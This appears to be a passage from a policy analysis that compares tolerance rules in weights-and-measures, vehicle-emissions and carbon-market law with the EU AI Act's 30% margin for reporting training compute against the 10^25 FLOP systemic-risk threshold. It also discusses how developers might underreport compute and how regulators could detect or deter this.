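The Measuring Instruments Directive sets a maximum permissible error (MPE) for water meters of 2% for cold water at normal flows and 5% at very low flows, but adds that the meter "shall not exploit the MPE or systematically favour any party". The European Union applies the same rule to gas, electricity and heat meters. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which member states must apply from October 2028, extends it to devices that determine the energy content of gas. In its latest water-meter recommendation, OIML (2024) makes the ban part of each meter's first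 verification. Testers have also used a numerical version of the rule, which requires that if all of a meter's errors have the same sign, at least one must be no larger than half the limit.

Under a similar rule in Handbook 44, a business's devices, such as the pumps at a petrol station, do not count as properly maintained if their errors are "predominantly" in the business's favour. Anyone who adjusts a device must also bring its error as close to zero as practicable, not just within the tolerance.

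The Illinois General Assembly's *Section 600.770 Maintenance of Equipment* (2008) sets a numerical threshold for "predominantly" for fuel pumps, which NIST does not. A station breaks the rule if most of its pumps err in its favour and their average error favours it by more than half the maintenance tolerance. It also breaks the rule if the average error for any one grade of fuel favours it by more than that amount.

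The Commission's guidelines have no equivalent to the Illinois test. A provider that always reported a figure 20% too low would stay within the guidelines' 30% margin every time, but it would fail the Illinois test if the limit were half that margin, or 15%.

This is the easiest trade measurement rule to apply to compute. The Commission could require providers to use their central estimate for each input, correct known biases and not use the margin to favour themselves. Most developers would benefit from underestimating their compute. A company that modifies another company's model would benefit from underestimating its own compute and overestimating the original model's, because both errors lower the ratio of the first to the second.

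### Finding bias in a series of reports

A regulator that has audited several of a developer's reports can test them for one-sided errors. If the developer's method is unbiased, each figure is as likely to be too low as too high. The chance that eight out of eight are too low is then:

(1/2)^8 = 1/256, or about 0.4%

Chance would therefore produce this result less than once in 200 times. The table gives the probabilities for some other results.

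| Reports audited | Reports too low | Probability without bias |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.1% |
| 8 | At least 7 | 3.5% |
| 8 | 8 | 0.4% |
| 12 | At least 10 | 1.9% |

The test assumes that the errors are independent, which they may not be. If a developer uses the same faulty formula for all eight models, one honest mistake can make every figure too low. Eight low figures are good evidence of bias but not of dishonesty. The regulator should ask the developer to correct its method and suspect exploitation only if the errors continue.

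The regulator's methods can also mislead it. An auditor that consistently counts too many operations will conclude that every developer reports too few. Auditing only suspicious reports has a similar effect, so the regulator should choose reports at random. Even if it audits eight reports from each of 20 unbiased developers, there is still about a 7.5% chance that at least one will have reported low figures in all eight.

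The sign test is simple but ignores the size of the errors. Suppose that random errors in the report and the audit together have a standard deviation of 10%. If a developer's figures are 15% too low on average, all eight will be too low only about 58% of the time. A test of the average error, with the same 0.4% risk of a false alarm, would detect this bias about 94% of the time. Neither test would reliably detect a bias of 5%, which the test of the average error would find only about 11% of the time.

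Few developers have trained eight models above the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but the regulator can include smaller models in the eight reports, because most providers of general-purpose models have to document training compute whatever the total. A habit of estimating low should also be visible in the figures for models far below the threshold.

### The average system for packaged goods

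Filling machines never put exactly the same amount in every package. The EU's 1976 Directive 76/211/EEC lets packers sell some underfilled packages, subject to a test of the batch's average and a limit for individual packages. The international Recommendation R 87 and the American Handbook 133 also combine these two kinds of test.

For a package labelled 500 g, the directive's tolerable error is 15 g. A batch has to meet three conditions:

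- The average content is at least 500 g.
- Few packages contain less than 485 g. R 87 sets the limit at 2.5%.
- No package contains less than 470 g, which is twice the tolerable error below the label.

How much a packer has to put in each package depends on the filling machine. In the next table, contents are assumed to follow a normal distribution, and "no package" is taken to mean one package in 10,000 in practice.

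| Standard deviation of the filling machine | Lowest average fill | Condition that determines it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 g | 500 g | Average of the batch |
| 8 g | 500.7 g | At most 2.5% below 485 g |
| 10 g | 507.2 g | None below 470 g |

A packer with an imprecise machine has to give away about 7 g of product per package, so it has a reason to buy a better machine. When inspectors test a batch, however, they allow for the uncertainty of their own sample. With 50 packages and a standard deviation of 8 g, a batch can pass under the directive's formula with a sample average as low as 497 g.

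Averaging doesn't suit compute thresholds. Customers who buy from the same packer many times get roughly what they paid for, because overfilled packages make up for light ones. But overestimating one model's compute doesn't reduce the risk from another that was wrongly classified as below the threshold. A regulator would also have too few audits for a precise average. With eight audits and errors of 10%, it would know a developer's average error only to within about 7 percentage points.

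The limits for individual packages are more useful because, unlike the Commission's margin, they specify what share of cases may fall outside the margin and set a second limit that no case may exceed. The guidelines could, for example, allow a model's true compute to be more than 30% above the reported figure in at most 2.5% of cases, and never more than 60% above it. If errors follow a normal distribution, the 2.5% condition is equivalent to a standard uncertainty of about 15%, which is the strictest reading of the current text.

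Trade law also limits bias and scatter separately in some cases. For some automatic catchweighers, machines that weigh packages one after another, the European Union sets one limit for the average error and another for the standard deviation. A regulator could do the same for a developer's audited reports. It could then distinguish a developer that always estimates low from one that is merely imprecise.

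### Speed cameras and the benefit of the doubt

Police in several countries subtract a set margin from a speed-camera reading before they fine a driver. In Germany, the usual deduction is 3 km/h for readings up to 100 km/h and 3% for higher ones, so a reading of 130 km/h counts as 126 km/h after rounding. For fixed cameras in France, the corresponding deductions are 5 km/h and 5%.

The deduction is a guard band above the limit, in the driver's favour, but it doesn't raise the limit itself. Someone who drives at 102 km/h in a 100 km/h zone is still breaking the law, but the police will not fine them. The size of the deduction depends on the type of device, so nobody has to calculate the uncertainty for each driver.

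European authorities give meter manufacturers a similar benefit of the doubt. WELMEC's *Common application for utility meters (water meters and thermal energy meters)* (2025), guidance from an association of legal metrology authorities, sets different rules for meters before and after they go on sale. If the permissible error is 2% and the test's expanded uncertainty is 0.6%, an authority can declare a meter already on the market non-conforming only if its average error is above 2.6%, the sum of the two.

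A manufacturer seeking approval for a new design gets no such allowance. WELMEC recommends that the test uncertainty be below a fifth of the permissible error. If that is impractical, the manufacturer and the test authority can agree on a reduced limit of 6/5 of the permissible error, minus the uncertainty. Here that limit is 2.4% − 0.6% = 1.8%. A meter with an error of 2.2% would fail its approval test, but an authority that found it on the market could not prove a breach.

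For compute, deductions would suit fines but not classification, like any band above the threshold. The Commission could publish a fixed deduction for each type of evidence. Converting the 95% confidence levels from the section on outside checks gives:

| Evidence | Deduction from the reading |
|---|---|
| Provider's records with measured utilisation | 14% |
| Power-based estimate, if as accurate as on the V100 bench | 25% |
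| Chip records with assumed utilisation | 49% |

A reading of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP from the provider's records would count as 1.03 × 10^25, enough to support a fine for failing to notify. The same reading from a power meter would count as 0.90 × 10^25, too little to support a fine. In both cases, the model could still have systemic-risk duties, just as the driver at 102 km/h still has to slow down.

### The missing reference standard

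All these rules rely on checks that are not available for training compute. An inspector can test a scale with weights that a chain of calibrations links to the definition of the kilogram. The inspector can also weigh the same object several times, and a packaging inspector can open dozens of packages from one batch. A large training run happens once, at great expense, and there is no certified quantity of FLOP to compare it with.

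Weights and measures law already accepts measurements that cannot be repeated, so the fact that a training run happens only once is less of a problem than it seems. A household cannot use the same water twice, so the law requires tests of the meter, and a meter that passes can be used for billing. OIML's 2024 recommendation requires type tests at six or more flow rates. The standard deviation of three readings at the same flow must be no more than a third of the permissible error. A durability test follows, after which the permissible error for an ordinary cold-water meter at normal flows rises from 2% to 2.5%.

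The equivalent for compute would be a certified counter that an independent laboratory had tested on *reference workloads*, which are training jobs short enough to repeat and with a known number of operations. The researcher who estimated compute from power draw used such jobs for calibration, but only on a single-board computer and two older chips.

Reference workloads would have to cover the conditions of real training, just as water meters are tested at different flow rates. They should include dense and mixture-of-experts models, short and long texts, several number formats, and the text generation that reinforcement learning requires. Some should run on thousands of chips, with interruptions. Each should come with two totals, one for all the operations the chips perform and one for those that count towards the threshold, because recomputation and padding add to the first total but not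 the second.

The counter would need an expanded uncertainty of no more than 10% to check a 30% tolerance. Existing chip counters may be close to this. Pedersen and colleagues found in controlled tests that they were accurate to 2 percentage points. For a chip running at 25% utilisation, that is an error of 8%, which is good enough. At 10% utilisation it would be an error of 20%, which is too large, and some later training stages run below 10%.

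A certified counter would also need protection from tampering. Handbook 44 requires electronic devices to have a seal that must be broken to change anything that affects accuracy, or another safeguard such as an audit trail. NIST treats an update to the measuring software like a change to the hardware. Some devices must log each changed setting, its new value, and the date and time. A chip counter would need similar controls on its firmware. An inspector could also run a reference workload on a random sample of the developer's chips before and after training.

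Even with a perfect counter, the inspector would have to check the developer's job records against the counting rules, because a total does not show what the operations were for.

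## How emissions rules handle measurement error

Governments limit how much pollution cars and power stations may emit, but the instruments that measure emissions in everyday use can be far less accurate than a shop scale. For years, European rules for cars allowed for this error by raising the limit, so a car could pass with a reading above the original limit. Emissions trading and carbon credit schemes mostly put the cost of uncertainty on the company that measures, which has to buy better meters, report higher emissions or accept fewer credits.

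### Road tests and the conformity factor

The EU's Euro 6 standard limits a new diesel car to 80 milligrams of nitrogen oxides (NOx), a group of harmful gases, per kilometre. Until 2017, a new model had to meet the limit only in a laboratory. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of breaking American standards. The company admitted that its software detected laboratory tests and switched off the emissions controls on the road. *Opinion of Advocate General Bobek* (2021) cites later tests in which almost all Euro 5 and Euro 6 diesel cars and vans significantly exceeded their NOx limits.

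The European Commission responded by adding a road test. A driver takes the car through town, country and motorway traffic for one and a half to two hours, with a portable measuring system attached to the exhaust. These systems are less accurate than laboratory equipment, so the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/646* (2016) multiplied the limit by a *conformity factor*. A car passed the road test if:

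road reading ≤ conformity factor × emission limit

This is a guard band above the limit. The table shows how it shrank for new types of diesel car.

| Conformity factor | Highest reading that passes | Regulation | Applied to new types |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | 168 mg/km | 2016/646 | September 2017 to December 2019, at the manufacturer's request |
| 1.5 | 120 mg/km | 2016/646 | Planned for January 2020 |
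| 1.43 | 114 mg/km | 2018/1832 | From January 2020 |
| 1.10 | 88 mg/km | 2023/443 | From September 2023 |

The factor of 1.5 never became compulsory. According to AECC's *Real Driving Emissions*, a fourth package of road-testing rules, adopted in May 2018, cut the margin from 0.5 to 0.43 before the 2020 deadline. The factor of 1.10 came with Euro 6e, a revision of the test procedure that left the emission limits unchanged. Dornoff (2022), in *Euro 6e*, notes that the revision also renamed the conformity factor the "PEMS margin", after the portable emissions measurement system, to make its purpose clearer.

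Euro 6e also changed the calculation. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2023/443* (2023), the tester divides the road reading by 1.10, and the final result must not exceed the emission limit. A reading of 88 mg/km therefore becomes 80 and just passes. This has the same effect as multiplying the limit by 1.10, but leaves the legal limit unchanged.

Euro 7 keeps this approach. It applies to new types of cars and vans from 29 November 2026, according to Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/1706* (2025), an entry in a Norwegian database of EU law. All road results must be below the Euro 7 limits, according to MarkLines' *The details of Ricardo EMLEG*. The tests follow UN Regulation 168, which was developed from the same text as the Euro 6e rules, so the 1.10 margin presumably still applies.

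### Instrument error and time for the industry

The original factor of 2.1 allowed readings 110% above the limit. The Commission attributed 50 percentage points of this to the portable instruments (40 mg/km for a diesel car) and the other 60 to something else (48 mg/km).

The regulation defined the 50% part as the additional uncertainty of portable equipment, and required the Commission to review it every year. This margin did not cover the laboratory's own error, which the Joint Research Centre (2015) put at up to 25% for a car emitting 60 mg/km, the Euro 6 limit for petrol cars. In effect, the limit itself already had to allow for laboratory error.

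The Commission gave two different reasons for the 60% part. In the regulation's preamble, it said the higher factor was meant to let manufacturers "gradually adapt" to the new tests. In court, it attributed the 60% to statistical uncertainty, because one test route can produce higher emissions than another. The Joint Research Centre (JRC) had modelled a range of 1.6 to 2.2, since there was still little experience of real tests, and the Commission chose 2.1 from that range.

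The first reason is more convincing. The extra 60% expired on a fixed date, whether or not the tests had become more consistent by then. The campaign group Transport & Environment blames national governments, which it says pushed through both the 110% and 50% tolerances after the Commission had proposed a small one.

Giving an industry time to adapt can be reasonable, especially when most of its products fail a new test. But a regulator should state that allowance separately from the one for instrument error, because measurements can show whether the allowance for error is too large, while the right length of a transition period is a political question.

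### What the reviews of the margin measured

The JRC reviewed the instrument margin three times between 2017 and 2020. *Real driving emissions* (Giechaskiel, Clairotte and colleagues, 2018) reports the first review, which used test data from members of the working group on road tests.

| Review | Main evidence | NOx margin |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Data from the working group | 0.24–0.43 |
| 2018–2019 | Tests of instruments from four manufacturers in real use | 0.32 |
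| 2020 | More than 550 road tests | 0.23 |

The wide range in the first review came from different assumptions about *zero drift*, a gradual change in an analyser's reading when no pollutant is present. Drift adds or subtracts a roughly fixed amount, so it matters most for clean cars. A drift equivalent to 8 mg/km is a 10% error for a car that emits 80 mg/km, but a 40% error for one that emits 20 mg/km. The 2018 rules adopted the top of the range, 0.43.

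The Joint Research Centre's *Real Driving Emissions* describes an experimental campaign for the second review to measure drift in real operation. The four manufacturers probably supplied the whole European market, according to DieselNet's *JRC publishes assessment report on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2020). Because the JRC had measurements instead of assumptions, it could recommend a margin well below 0.43.

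The third review lowered the figure again. DieselNet's *JRC releases updated assessment on PEMS measurement uncertainty* (2021) attributes this partly to a new method of assessing drift and partly to better exhaust flow meters, whose uncertainty in urban driving had fallen from 10% to 7.5%.

The eventual margin of 0.10 was less than half of what the 2020 review recommended. The preamble to the 2023 regulation cites the last two reviews and mentions the accompanying change in calculation, but does not explain why the margin was so much lower. Scientific evidence narrowed the range of defensible margins, but regulators still had to choose one.

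Cars became cleaner even while the factor was generous. A Commission announcement reproduced in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility* reports that road tests had greatly reduced emissions from new types. Dornoff, who works for an independent research organisation, also describes the tests as a success. This suggests that a binding measurement with a wide margin can reduce emissions more than a strict limit that manufacturers can meet by cheating, though it does not show that the margin had to be so wide.

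### The case brought by Paris, Brussels and Madrid

Three cities with serious air pollution challenged the factors of 2.1 and 1.5. They argued that the Commission had loosened a limit that only the EU's legislators could change. In *Ville de Paris v Commission* (2018), the General Court of the European Union agreed and annulled the provision that set the factors.

The court's main reason was that the Commission had no power to change the 80 mg/km limit. The European Parliament and the Council had set the limit in a 2007 regulation, which required cars to comply in normal use. The Commission could adopt test procedures and change "non-essential" parts of that regulation, but the court considered the limit essential. Multiplying the limit by 1.5 or 2.1 changed it in practice, even though the figure in the regulation was still 80.

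The court distinguished this from correcting the measurement. If the margin of error is small enough, an authority can adjust a reading for known instrument error and still check with reasonable reliability whether the car meets the limit. Euro 6e later used this approach.

The size of the factors was a second problem. A margin of 50% of the 80 mg/km limit is 40 mg/km. The court reasoned that if the instrument could really be that wrong, a car with a reading of 120 mg/km might have emitted anything from 80 to 160 mg/km, so the test could not show whether it complied. The Commission replied that every car also had to pass the laboratory test, but the court saw no guarantee that a car over the limit that passed the road test would fail in the laboratory.

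The court was also unconvinced by the statistical argument for the extra 60%. The usual remedy for unrepresentative tests is to make each one more representative or to run more tests. The rules already controlled the mix of roads, the altitude and the driving speeds in detail.

Germany, Hungary and the Commission appealed. The Commission argued that the court had confused the limit with the method of checking it. It said the new tests supplemented the old ones, so enforcement could only have become stricter. Bobek, who advised the Court of Justice as an Advocate General, accepted that the tests had probably improved matters in practice. But he compared the new rules with the existing legal requirement of full compliance with 80 mg/km. He reasoned that a checking method can change a limit without anyone amending the text if it is lenient enough.

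The Court of Justice did not decide that question because it dismissed the cities' actions as inadmissible. *The Court of Justice sets aside the judgment of the General Court* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2022) explains that the cities had no right to bring the case because the regulation did not directly concern them. The regulation governed which cars could go on the market and did not stop cities from restricting traffic.

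The annulment never took effect. The General Court of the European Union said in *The General Court upholds the actions brought by the cities of Paris* (2018) that the factors would stay in force during any appeal and for up to 12 months after an appeal was dismissed. The appeal succeeded, so the 2018 judgment has no legal force, but no higher court has rejected its reasoning about the factors.

The lower margin in Euro 6e had more than one cause. Dornoff presents it as a consequence of the 2018 ruling, which may well have added pressure, but the 2016 regulation already required annual reviews, and the cut to 1.43 came before the ruling. Member states approved the factor of 1.10 in July 2022, six months after the Commission won its appeal.

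### What the case suggests about the 30% margin

The margin for training compute allows a provider to report up to 1.43 times the true figure, the same ratio as the former car factor, which applied from 2020. By the General Court's reasoning, a report of 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP with a 30% error could not show whether a model was above the threshold, because the true figure could be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.3 × 10^25.

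The conformity factor decided whether a car passed, so a diesel that emitted 110 mg/km on the road could gain approval and go on sale. The 30% margin, however, only describes how accurate a provider's report should be and does not move the threshold. It also covers errors in both directions, whereas the conformity factor could only help the manufacturer.

The Commission also has more power over the compute threshold than it had over the NOx limit. It can change the 10^25 figure by delegated act if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects, but it cannot change it through guidelines.

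The analogy becomes much closer if the Commission, when enforcing the Act, never questions a provider whose reported figure is below the threshold and within 30% of the true one. Providers of models of up to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP would then avoid the systemic-risk duties, and the effective threshold would have moved without a delegated act, which is the kind of change Bobek described. The Commission could prevent this by stating in the guidelines that the 30% margin does not affect whether a model meets the threshold.

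An outsider might find it hard to challenge such a practice in court. Three large cities failed to show that a binding regulation directly concerned them, and a civil society group would probably have even less chance against non-binding guidelines. Settling the point in the text is therefore better than relying on litigation.

The Commission could also use the history of the car margin as a model for revising the 30%. It could ask the JRC to test estimation methods on reference workloads, publish the results and review the margin every year. If developers need time to improve their records, the Commission could grant it openly, with an end date. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1832* (2018) also warns car manufacturers not to exploit the tolerances in laboratory tests, a principle similar to the one for utility meters.

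### Substitute data for power stations

Many American power stations must measure their sulphur dioxide emissions continuously and hold an allowance for each ton they emit. Analysers sometimes fail, and a station that could report zero for the missing hours would have a reason to let its analysers fail. Federal rules (40 CFR Part 75, *Missing Data Substitution Procedures*, eCFR) instead require the owner to fill in a value for every hour in which a unit burned fuel without a valid measurement.

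The value depends on how reliable the monitor has been. The table gives the rules for sulphur dioxide, where availability is the share of past operating hours with valid data.

| Availability | Short gap | Longer gap |
|---|---|---|
| 95% or more | Up to 24 hours: average of the hours before and after | 90th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
| 90% to under 95% | Up to 8 hours: average of the hours before and after | 95th percentile of the last 720 valid hours, or the average if higher |
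| 80% to under 90% | Highest value in the last 720 valid hours | The same |
| Under 80% | Maximum potential concentration | The same |

The maximum potential concentration is the highest level the unit could plausibly produce, for example with its highest-sulphur fuel and no working controls. It also applies when a new monitor has no valid data.

Suppose a station normally emits 200 parts per million and its analyser fails for two days. Over the last 720 valid hours before the failure, the 90th percentile of its readings was 260, and its maximum potential is 1,000. If the analyser's availability is 97%, the owner reports 260 for the missing hours, 30% more than the station probably emitted. If availability is 75%, the owner reports 1,000 and needs five times as many allowances for those hours as the station's actual emissions would probably have required.

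In *Monitoring Insights* (2021), the EPA accepts that the strictest substitute values for missing data are likely to overestimate emissions, while the mildest are unlikely to do so by much. An owner can avoid most of the extra cost by repairing faults quickly or keeping a backup analyser. It is hard to tell how much of the monitors' reliability is due to this incentive, because the equipment has also improved.

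Part 75 treats bias in a similar way. If a periodic comparison with a reference method shows that a monitor reads significantly low, the owner must multiply later readings by a correction factor. If the monitor reads high, the owner may not adjust the readings down and can lower the reported emissions only by recalibrating the monitor.

### Accuracy tiers in the EU's carbon market

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, factories and power stations surrender one allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Most calculate their emissions from the amount of fuel they burn and its carbon content. The EU's monitoring rules set four accuracy tiers for the amount of fuel:

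| Tier | Maximum uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5% |
| 2 | 5% |
| 3 | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.5% |

These are expanded uncertainties at 95% confidence, whereas the Commission's compute guidelines don't include a confidence level. Installations that emit more than 50,000 tonnes a year generally have to meet the highest tier for their main fuels, while smaller ones can use lower tiers. An operator can also ask for a lower tier if the required one is technically infeasible or would cost more than the improvement is worth.

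The operator still reports its central estimate, with nothing added for uncertainty, but it has to pay to install and calibrate better meters to reduce that uncertainty. The stricter percentage for large emitters makes sense because their errors are larger in tonnes. An error of 1.5% at a plant that emits a million tonnes is 15,000 tonnes, while an error of 7.5% at a plant that emits 40,000 tonnes is 3,000.

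An independent verifier then checks the annual report against a *materiality level*, the size of error that would make the report unsatisfactory. This level is 5% of total emissions for small and medium installations and 2% for the largest, and it helps the verifier decide how closely to look. The operator must correct every error the verifier finds, including those below this level.

If an operator does not submit a satisfactory report, the national authority estimates its emissions conservatively. Otherwise, an operator with poor records could gain by not reporting.

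### Discounts for uncertain carbon credits

Carbon credits reward a project for emissions it prevents, such as by protecting a forest. The developer wants the figure to be high, so conservative schemes subtract something when the measurement is uncertain. The Forest Carbon Partnership Facility, which the World Bank runs, uses fixed steps based on the 90% confidence interval:

| Uncertainty of the reduction | Discount |
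|---|---|
| Up to 15% | 0% |
| Over 15%, up to 30% | 4% |
| Over 30%, up to 60% | 8% |
| Over 60%, up to 100% | 12% |
| Over 100% | 15% |

A project with an estimated reduction of one million tonnes and an uncertainty of 40% would receive 920,000 credits. If better forest surveys cut the uncertainty to 14%, it would receive the full million. The developer can compare the value of the extra 80,000 credits with the cost of the surveys. It has no reason to cut the uncertainty further, from 14% to 10%, because the project would receive the full million either way.

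TREES, a standard for national and regional forest programmes, uses a continuous formula instead of a stepped discount. It sets the discount at 0.524 times the standard uncertainty. If errors follow a normal distribution, the true emissions reduction then has a 70% chance of being at least as large as the credited amount. Every improvement in accuracy lowers the discount, without the sudden jumps between steps.

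These discounts account only for random error. Many critics of forest credits argue that developers exaggerate how much forest would have disappeared without the project. A discount based on survey error does not correct an exaggerated baseline. Similarly, an allowance for uncertain chip records would not correct a compute estimate that leaves out synthetic data.

### What each device would mean for training compute

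Suppose a developer estimates its training compute at 0.94 × 10^25 FLOP, with average utilisation of 40%. With good records, it lacks utilisation data for 4% of its chip-hours, and its standard uncertainty is 5%. With poor records, those figures rise to 25% and 15%. Even the estimate from poor records meets the strictest reading of the 30% margin, and under simple acceptance the developer would not notify in either case.

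*Substitute data.* A regulator could let the developer fill small gaps with average utilisation but require full peak speed once more than 20% of the data was missing. With good records, the estimate would stay at 0.94 × 10^25. With poor records, the missing quarter would count for 2.5 times as much:

0.75 × 0.94 + 0.25 × 0.94 × 2.5 = 1.29 (in units of 10^25 FLOP)

*Accuracy tiers.* The required accuracy could depend on how close the estimate is to the threshold. An expanded uncertainty of 30% would be enough for estimates up to 0.75 × 10^25, because the model would still be below the threshold if its true compute were 30% higher than estimated. Above that, the limit could be 10%, roughly what a careful architecture-based estimate can achieve. The good records would qualify, but a developer with the poor ones would have to improve its estimate before relying on it.

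A developer near the threshold wants a low compute figure, so the regulator would add the TREES percentage instead of subtracting it. The regulator would add 2.6% for the good records and 7.9% for the poor ones.

| Rule | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Central estimate only | 0.94 × 10^25 | 0.94 × 10^25 |
| Substitute data | 0.94 × 10^25 | 1.29 × 10^25 |
| Accuracy tiers | 0.94 × 10^25 | Not accepted until uncertainty falls to 10% |
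| Addition for uncertainty | 0.96 × 10^25 | 1.01 × 10^25 |

Under each device, the developer with good records stays below the threshold, while the one with poor records has to notify or measure better. But the incentive would be weaker than in the schemes these devices come from, because a power station pays for every extra ton it reports, whereas a higher compute figure matters only if it crosses a threshold. A developer at 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP could keep poor records and still stay below the threshold.

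Substitute data would be the harshest of the three. Chips never train at full peak speed for long, so 1.29 × 10^25 is almost certainly too high. Using the highest utilisation recorded during the run would be fairer. If that was 50%, the total would be 1.00 × 10^25, right at the threshold. The addition for uncertainty is milder and easier to justify, because it means notifying whenever the chance of exceeding the threshold is above 30%. By the earlier formula, this implies that a false exemption is about 2.3 times as bad as a false classification.

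Both have a legal weakness in the EU. The AI Act's threshold refers to the compute actually used, so classifying models by an inflated figure would lower the threshold in practice. If the Commission could not loosen the NOx limit through a test procedure, it presumably could not tighten the compute threshold through guidelines. It would need a delegated act or a change to the AI Act.

Accuracy tiers avoid this problem because they regulate only how accurately the provider must measure the figure, without adjusting it. They would be the easiest of the three to add to the guidelines, which already include an accuracy requirement and a request that providers document their uncertainties. The Commission would have to specify the confidence level, tighten the limit near the threshold and require providers to correct any error they find, however small.

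## What tolerance margins lead developers to do

A developer that estimates its model's training compute at 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP can avoid all the EU's systemic-risk duties if it finds a reason to lower the estimate by 5%, because the threshold is 10^25. A developer with an estimate of 0.3 × 10^25 gains nothing by lowering it, since its model is already well below the threshold. Economists call this kind of threshold a *notch*, meaning a point where a small change in a measured quantity causes a large change in obligations. A tolerance margin can make it easier for developers to avoid these duties, and it can also affect how carefully they measure compute and how large a model they train.

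### Using up the margin

The effective threshold would rise to 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP if the European Commission never questioned an error of up to 30% of the reported figure. A provider could then plan to use the whole margin, for example by training a model with 1.29 × 10^25 FLOP and reporting 0.995 × 10^25. Judging by the pattern of the April 2025 model counts, about eight of the 30 models above the legal threshold would have been trained with between 1.0 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP.

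Carmakers have used tolerances in this way. The transport research organisation ICCT (2013) compared official carbon dioxide figures from Europe's old laboratory test with emissions on the road. It concluded that manufacturers appeared to be taking advantage of the test's tolerances, but found nothing illegal. The gap between official and on-road emissions widened most after 2007–2008, when several countries began to tax cars by their carbon dioxide emissions and the EU introduced a mandatory limit. Transport & Environment estimates that flexible test rules accounted for 5 percentage points of the gap in 2002 and 24 points in 2014.

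Carmakers' declared CO2 emissions went from below the measured values to above them when the EU introduced a new test. BVRLA's *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels* reports that manufacturers typically declared values about 4% below the measured ones under the old test. Under the new one, the Joint Research Centre found that declared values averaged 4.5% above the measured ones across 114 data sets. Oeko-Institut's *CO2 emission standards for cars and vans* explains that high values had become useful to manufacturers because the proposed rules would base the 2025 and 2030 limits on the 2021 level.

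Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives the example of a car that truly emits 100 grams per kilometre. Manipulating the test raises the measured figure to 105, and the manufacturer then declares a higher value of about 110. A required cut of 15% from that value sets the limit at 93.5, only 6.5% below the car's true emissions. Manufacturers denied any trickery, but the reversal is hard to explain as random error.

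### Reporting the lower of two estimates

The Commission lets providers choose how to estimate training compute, so a provider could make both a hardware-based and an architecture-based estimate and report the lower one. Even if each estimate were unbiased, the reported figure would be too low on average.

If two independent estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard uncertainty of σ, the lower one is on average σ ÷ √π, or 0.564σ, below the true value. The lowest of three is on average 0.846σ below it. With a standard uncertainty of 15%, these average errors are 8.5% and 12.7%. The table also shows how often the lowest estimate would put a model below the threshold when its true compute is above it.

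| Estimates to choose from | Average error of the lowest | Below 10^25 if the true figure is 1.1 × 10^25 | Below 10^25 if the true figure is 1.2 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 27% | 13% |
| 2 | −8.5% | 47% | 25% |
| 3 | −12.7% | 61% | 35% |

The advantage is smaller when the estimates share inputs. If the errors of two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the lower one is only 6.0% too low on average.

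American fuel-economy rules address selective reporting. A carmaker can repeat a test to seek a better result, but it must report every valid test, and the official rating is the average. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) notes that this limits how much a carmaker can gain by retesting. The Commission's guidelines have no such rule. A provider that believes the higher of two compute estimates but reports the lower one is hardly using its "best judgement", but the Commission may never learn that the higher estimate exists.

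### Keeping poor records

With a flat margin of 30%, a developer whose estimate is accurate to 5% gets the same treatment as one whose estimate is accurate to 30%. Better records lower the risk of an honest mistake and a fine, but they leave the developer less room to choose a convenient figure. If a model's true compute is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, a developer with an uncertainty of 5% can defend any report between about 1.05 and 1.16 × 10^25, while a developer with an uncertainty of 30% can defend one as low as 0.85 × 10^25.

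There is no direct evidence that tolerance margins lead developers to keep poor records, but car tests show what can happen when a measurement procedure is loose. *Who Benefits When Firms Game Corrective Policies?* (Reynaert and Sallee, 2019) compares cars' laboratory fuel ratings with their fuel consumption on the road, calculated from the fuel purchases and odometer readings of more than 250,000 Dutch drivers over 12 years. The gap was small and fairly stable for cars built before 2007. For 2014 models it averaged more than 50%, and about 65% of the apparent improvement in fuel consumption since the new policies began was false.

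The carmakers paid the test facilities, and the rules did not expressly forbid them to submit modified cars. They removed mirrors, taped over seams and overinflated tyres. Most drivers in the sample had company cars and did not pay for their own fuel, so they may have driven less economically than others. Their driving could affect the size of the gap but would not easily explain why it grew so quickly. The study measures the effect of a loose procedure as a whole, so it cannot show how much a numerical tolerance would contribute.

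In Reynaert and Sallee's simulations, regulation roughly tripled a carmaker's gain from gaming the test when all its competitors were honest. A developer that measures carefully may therefore lose out to one that doesn't. Car buyers in the simulations also usually benefited from gaming, because it lowered compliance costs and therefore prices. If this holds for AI, a developer's customers would have little reason to complain about a low compute estimate, and other people would bear more of the risk from a model that had avoided the safety duties.

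### Avoiding a precautionary band

A guard band below the threshold leads some developers to notify unnecessarily. In the earlier calculation, a decision point of 0.80 × 10^25 FLOP resulted in about ten unnecessary notifications for 30 models above the threshold. The Commission's small safety staff would have to review these notifications.

Other developers would train smaller models. One that planned to use 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could stay below the band by cutting its run by 16%. MIRI, a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, cites an estimate in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, better methods would make up for the cut in about two months.

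Developers would do more harm if they saved compute by leaving out safety training. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, raised this possibility in 2025. It objected to a draft rule that would have added a modifier's compute to the original model's, because companies might avoid minor safety modifications to stay below 10^25 FLOP. The submission argues for looser rules in general and gives no example of a company doing this.

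The Commission dropped that rule for modifiers, but a provider still has to add up the compute used to train its own model. A provider at 0.99 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reason to skip a safety stage that used another 0.02 × 10^25, because the total would cross the 10^25 threshold. A guard band would only move this incentive to a lower compute level. The exemption for safety work that Casper and colleagues propose could weaken the incentive.

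### How precisely firms aim for a threshold

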